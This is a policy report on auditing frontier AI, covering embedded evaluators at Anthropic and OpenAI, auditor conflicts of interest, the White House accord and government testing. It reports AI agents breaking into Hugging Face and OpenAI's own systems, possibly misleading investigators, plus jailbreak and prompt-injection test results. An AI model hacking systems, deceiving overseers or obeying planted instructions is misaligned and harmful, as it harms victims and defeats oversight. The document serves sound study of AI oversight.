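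### Audits before the 2026 agreements

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, published initial best practices for third-party assessments in 2025, which Brundage and colleagues counted among several promising but early developments. They also identified METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

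In survey answers collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside testers could publish freely about a model once it was on sale, but needed the company's approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its own report on the model.

Access improved in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

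In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised deeper access. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they could watch a model develop during training and talk directly to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies and evaluators so had to negotiate the terms themselves.

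### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six team members got company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions of some sensitive information. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

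For the study of AI-driven research at Anthropic mentioned earlier, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

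METR also used this access to check part of a risk report Anthropic published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR used a private version of the report and extensive non-public data to reach this view, so an outsider with only the public version would have struggled to make the same case.

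METR's work looks like a narrow AAL-2 audit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR had the time and internal evidence for that level, but it studied one risk, whereas a full AAL-2 audit would examine the company's practices more broadly.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own subject.

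Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. It will look at whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether anyone would notice. The team starts with access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some of OpenAI's researchers.

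Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role sounds like contract work, and it does seem closer to consulting than to an audit.

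Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and identify those OpenAI refused.

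All four can publish, within limits. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders know least about those models. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete report.

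Apollo can publish a claim from an interview, such as an engineer's statement that a monitoring system was down for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true account can stay private if OpenAI doesn't confirm it and no other record of the event exists.

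Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements fall short of it, as Transluce says of its own pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If someone who is not on Apollo's list of pre-approved employees contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

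The limits could affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned in December that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. A narrow sample is a particular problem for two of Apollo's questions: whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal use, and whether anyone would notice. One example would settle the first question, but finding none in selected records would be only weak evidence that models haven't tried.

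### The risk of leaks

The main objection to deep access, as to sharing training records, is that it could expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The fear is reasonable because, as Brundage and colleagues note, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and every extra person with access gives spies another way to get them.

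Companies considering a merger manage a similar risk with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise divide the work so that no one person sees everything, and its staff could use monitored laptops. METR (2026) reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

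Secure enclaves may eventually reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried running an auditor's questions on a developer's model inside an enclave, so that neither side has to hand over its secrets. So far they have done this only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

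Some protections would weaken the audit. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams. That might deter theft, but Brundage and colleagues want to keep developers away from the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Another idea was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could comply by using separate teams, but it would lose some of the benefit of comparing developers, and few people are qualified to staff them.

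The hardest cases are those in which the evidence itself must stay secret. To judge how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR needed details that would help a competitor speed up its own research. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as an attempt to remove this kind of information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, the unredacted report go to an outside oversight body, which could also inspect the auditor's work.

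## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

Suppose an auditor earns a third of its income, $1 million a year, from Heron's developer. In October it finds that a simple attack defeats Heron's safeguards. If the auditor says so plainly, the developer may hire someone else next year. The auditor could try to keep the contract without lying, by calling the attack "sophisticated", leaving the worst test out of the summary, or delaying the report until Heron has launched.

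An auditor has a conflict of interest when its income depends on the company it judges, because the public relies on its honesty. Credit rating agencies face the same problem when the companies whose debt they rate pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

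### An experiment with polluting factories

Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules already included safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Still, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

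The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them followed new rules:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- **Pay:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
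- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and 29% of their audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Average pollution at the plants under those rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

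In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one set with its audits under the other and found the same result, which showed that the new rules had changed how the same auditors behaved.

The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. The researchers argue that each rule needed the others. If the regulator had only raised the pay, plants could still have bribed their auditors. If it had only added back-checks, an auditor would still have won business by being known as lenient. If it had only assigned auditors at random, the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

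### What carries over to AI

The lesson about payment is the easiest to apply. Developers could pay into a fund that hires the auditors and sets a fee high enough for proper work. A low price could be a warning sign here too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited frontier audit costs at least $300,000, so a developer that paid $50,000 probably didn't get a frontier audit.

Random assignment is harder when there are few developers and qualified auditors. The auditor would also see trade secrets, so a developer could reasonably object to one that had just taken a job with a rival. A public body could draw the auditor by lot from an approved list and let the developer reject an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest. The developer still couldn't choose the most lenient one.

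Back-checks of AI audits would need to be much more frequent. An auditor who audits 15 plants a year, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has a 96% chance of at least one back-check that year. At the same rate, an AI auditor that completes two audits a year would have a 36% chance. A supervisor would need to recheck part of nearly every AI audit to have a similar effect.

AI audits are also harder to recheck than chimney samples, which should give similar numbers whichever engineer takes them. Two honest AI auditors may choose different attacks and reach different conclusions. A back-checker could at least rerun the first auditor's saved tests on the same weights, using the hashes described earlier to confirm that the developer had not swapped the model.

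Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. An honest report on Heron would have much less effect if nobody could act on it. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

### Accountants and aircraft

US companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a separate body now supervises those auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron the year before and a further $27 million from other work. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The same law restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and required a committee of independent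 directors to choose the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Supervision has not made the audits reliably good. PCAOB inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, investors would not know about these failures without the inspections.

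The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of having a company's own staff carry out official checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough people to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. The 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

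A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the authorised employees had known about safety problems and not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each authorised employee and banned managers from interfering with their work. A government short of AI experts might similarly want to authorise a developer's own testers. Those testers would know Heron better than anyone, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice what the testers left out.

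### Four ways to arrange an audit

These cases suggest four designs for AI.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can discipline the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hired auditor | Developer | Usually the developer | No dedicated supervisor | The auditor may soften findings to keep the client |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Licensing body | The developer can pick the most lenient licensee |
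| Publicly assigned auditor | Public body | Central fund | Public body | Few candidates, and slow appointments |
| Public auditor | Government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Government and courts | Hard to recruit experts, and open to political pressure |

A developer can hire an auditor within weeks, without waiting for a new law, and can pick people it trusts with its secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* argues that outside assessors add rigour and protect a company against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what it expects. That helps a developer that wants to know the truth, but letting developers choose their own auditors is weakest as a safeguard when they would rather not know.

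Licensing adds a penalty for bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit that would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable audit. The developer would still pay under most versions of this plan, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives.

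An auditor assigned by a public body, as in Gujarat, has to satisfy that body to be chosen again. This is a better incentive as long as the public body wants accurate reports. But assignment doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because a firm that audits Heron for the government may also hope to sell consulting to its developer.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for public auditors. It compares nine auditing systems and finds that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where failures are severe, risks are hard to verify and a few companies dominate. Private auditors did more where there were many companies to check and the information was less sensitive, as with annual financial reports.

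Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests of the most dangerous capabilities, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. In their proposal, private auditors under public supervision could examine company governance and most security practices, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, including up to a dozen to collect evidence on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

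The estimate is rough. It scales staffing levels in other industries to the revenue of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion, but a company whose revenue doubles doesn't necessarily need twice as many audits. The nine cases also show who does the auditing but not whether it works. Even so, an agency with 30 people could hardly investigate several threats at every leading developer.

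Governments also have conflicts of interest. An intelligence agency might want to use Heron's hacking ability, or a president might want a national champion to launch before a foreign rival. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. The split Stein and colleagues propose would help a little, because a private auditor that found a problem could contradict an official who had downplayed it.

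### The White House accord

The United States has so far chosen developer-hired auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, each made four commitments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls will monitor what frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls will cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems.
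2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan also lists 31 December as the deadline for each company to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The board committee's deadline is softer because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external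 auditor*.

The board committee is useful because an auditor that can report to independent directors depends less on the managers whose work it criticises. Congress gave such committees a role in financial auditing for the same reason. But the published commitments don't specify what qualifies an auditor, what it may see, how thorough the audit must be, whether the public will learn the result, or what happens if a company ignores the findings. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm in December for three weeks of limited tests.

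The timing is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place. Companies write those standards themselves, though they have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared ones. If the shared standards turn out vague, the auditors will have the same trouble as anyone who tries to enforce today's safety frameworks.

Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord is voluntary, which made it quick to adopt. It covers companies that had published little about outside audits, but it does almost nothing to reduce the conflict of interest.

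### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how a conflict of interest can arise without a fee. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

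OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the team raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They estimated that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board where the attackers coordinated.

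OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out similar incidents earlier in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or how it planned to prevent another one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR's assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore had an independent account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI's description of the repairs.

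The three-person team also had only six days, far too little time to read the many transcripts that ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team sometimes didn't catch for a while, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled the team.

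METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It was unusually candid about its dependence on good relations with developers. Its investigators knew that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, but a central fund wouldn't, because METR needs the company's permission more than its money.

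In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal, 2026). METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and for sharing more data when asked. Both can be right, because OpenAI shared data generously within a scope it had set itself. An auditor that could set its own scope would probably have included the later break-in and the repairs, since they bear most directly on whether it could happen again.

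METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers lead, or at least review, these investigations.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects the researchers with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

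OpenAI said of the AI safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' public letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

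On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal when chatting with Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

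In its public statement, OpenAI did not identify the information or say what the researchers did with it, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company may have good reason to act if staff send secrets through an app it can't check, and disappearing messages also destroy evidence that might have cleared them. But OpenAI chose the auditor, wrote the rules on sensitive information and decided who had broken them. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, employees with something awkward to tell an evaluator now have a reason to keep quiet. The three researchers warned of this effect on open disagreement inside the company.

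A developer could reduce employees' fear of talking to auditors by stating in writing what they may disclose and through which channel. Legal protection would be stronger, because the company could not withdraw it. The law could let auditors interview any employee in private and ban retaliation for honest answers, while still allowing a company to punish someone who gave the same information to a competitor.

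### Liability, standards and staff

Suppose the auditor approves Heron's safeguards, and a criminal then uses Heron to shut down a hospital. The hospital should be able to hold the auditor responsible for skipping tests it claimed to have run. But if the auditor worked carefully and missed an attack that nobody had thought of, a ruinous lawsuit would mainly discourage others from becoming auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, designed to leave careless ones liable.

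Unlimited liability for auditors would make little sense at current prices. An auditor that earned $500,000 from an audit could not pay for $1 billion of damage, and would either stay out of the market or write a report too cautious to be useful. A cap on damages, compulsory insurance and the threat of losing its licence would probably work better. Insurers would then have a reason to identify careless auditors.

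Safe harbours depend on standards, because a court needs something to compare the auditor's work with. Public auditors could help develop these standards. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, health care and several other industries learned from continued access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines and could later leave more of the auditing to private firms. This supports starting with more public auditing than a mature system would need. The Boeing case is a reason for the public body to keep some of its experts when it hands over the work.

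The shortage of qualified people complicates every design. An auditor of Heron may need specialists in machine learning, computer security and biological weapons. Many of the best candidates work for developers or recently left them. Making them wait two years before auditing a former employer would protect independence but shrink an already small pool. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could form consortia or subcontract to fill gaps in expertise. They also suggest that accreditation could have tiers and specialities, so that a security firm could qualify to check how a company protects its model weights without being expert in biology.

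A small pool also makes auditors hard to punish. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its criminal conviction over Enron, leaving four giant accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. METR already has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a supervisor suspended it for a serious mistake, two leading developers would lose an evaluator at once, and few organisations could take over the work.

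## What do government evaluators test, and who sees the results?

If METR could no longer evaluate OpenAI's models, a government laboratory could still ask to test them. The laboratory could also use information that METR isn't allowed to have.

### What a government can add

Suppose Heron explains how to build a component of a nuclear weapon. A weapons scientist at the US Energy Department can tell whether the explanation would work, but a private auditor can't, because the correct design is secret. An intelligence agency knows which techniques foreign hackers already use, so it can judge whether Heron would teach them anything new. People with security clearances (official permission to see secrets) can make these comparisons in a secure facility without revealing which of Heron's answers were right.

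CAISI gets this expertise through TRAINS, a taskforce set up when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The taskforce brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Government evaluators have no commercial stake in the result, so they avoid the conflict of interest that a developer's paid auditors face. In the United States and the United Kingdom, however, they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

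CAISI, the US institute, is much smaller than UK AISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes part of a government loan and puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

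### Testing for cyberattacks

The simplest cyber test is a "capture the flag" challenge. Evaluators hide a string of text in a system with a deliberate flaw, and the model passes if it breaks in and finds the text. These challenges are easy to score, but a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence. UK AISI therefore builds simulated networks as well.

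In April 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. UK AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. A complete takeover required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos took over the network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

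An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of taking over the network, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one takeover. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize Mythos for setting off alarms, so the result is better evidence about small, poorly defended companies than about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

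### Testing for chemical and biological weapons

Evaluators start with written questions and ask experts to judge the answers, because they can't make a nerve agent to find out whether Heron's instructions work.

DualChem, a recent test that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which were right about 50% of the time, and the best model scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but the results come from Scale's research and are not an official CAISI evaluation.

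Evaluators try to measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. A score of 67% doesn't show how much a model would help a criminal, because a beginner may not know which third of the answers are wrong, or may be able to find the right ones in a textbook.

An uplift experiment might give 100 beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a weapon. Half of them, chosen at random, can use the internet, and the other half can use the internet and Heron. If 10 of the first 50 succeed and 25 of the second 50 do, Heron has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the result depends on who takes part. CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluations on 24 November, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands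 for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

### Testing safeguards

Evaluators also look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later.

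In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. To test whether outsiders could hijack an agent, CAISI gave each agent an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those running the American models. Inside the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

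When CAISI also tried a common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap matters less than it seems, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a determined criminal could retrain the model to remove its refusals anyway. The hijacking result is more useful to a business choosing a model, since the business would be the victim of a hijacking.

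### From voluntary agreements to silence

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency or include the other frontier developers. The institute and UK AISI nevertheless chose to publish results from their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

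On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It also said developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The public has seen reports on only a small share of the evaluations. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

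CAISI's public reports stopped in June. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Officials reportedly ordered the pause because they were concerned that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

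Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that they had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The DeepSeek example supports his case because anyone can download those models, and a warning is useful only if it reaches the people using them.

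UK AISI's work remained more visible than CAISI's. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The documents may understate CAISI's work, since its findings could have stayed confidential. But Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market, and to have had little influence on that decision, which other officials made.

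### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a testing process for advanced models. They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, and several White House officials. CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit, is part of NIST, so the order gave it an indirect role.

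The agencies' first task was to create the classified benchmarks and the threshold that define a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

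The second task was to create a voluntary framework for the government's review, which can last up to 30 days. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and the government can help choose which trusted partners get a covered model next. The framework must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by government insiders.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often count them from public release. Suppose Heron's developer plans to give it to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government would get access on 1 September at the earliest, up to a month before the banks and two months before the public. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

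The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, so the NSA director's designation of Heron wouldn't require the developer to hand it over or delay its launch. Any power to stop a release has to come from another law.

The designation covers only cyber capabilities. If Heron could help someone make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking, it would not qualify. CAISI could still test Heron's chemistry capabilities under its own agreement with the developer.

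The three lead agencies are also very unequal. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. That probably leaves the NSA with most of the relevant expertise and the final decision.

### A framework the public can't read

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the government had completed the framework by its deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official also did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

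White House staff met companies the next day. The government planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That left out other developers, outside researchers and allied governments. It was unclear whether the framework was finished, since *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called it a draft that some of the companies had gone to Washington to review. The framework may contain few surprises, because Semafor reported that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

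The White House still had not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

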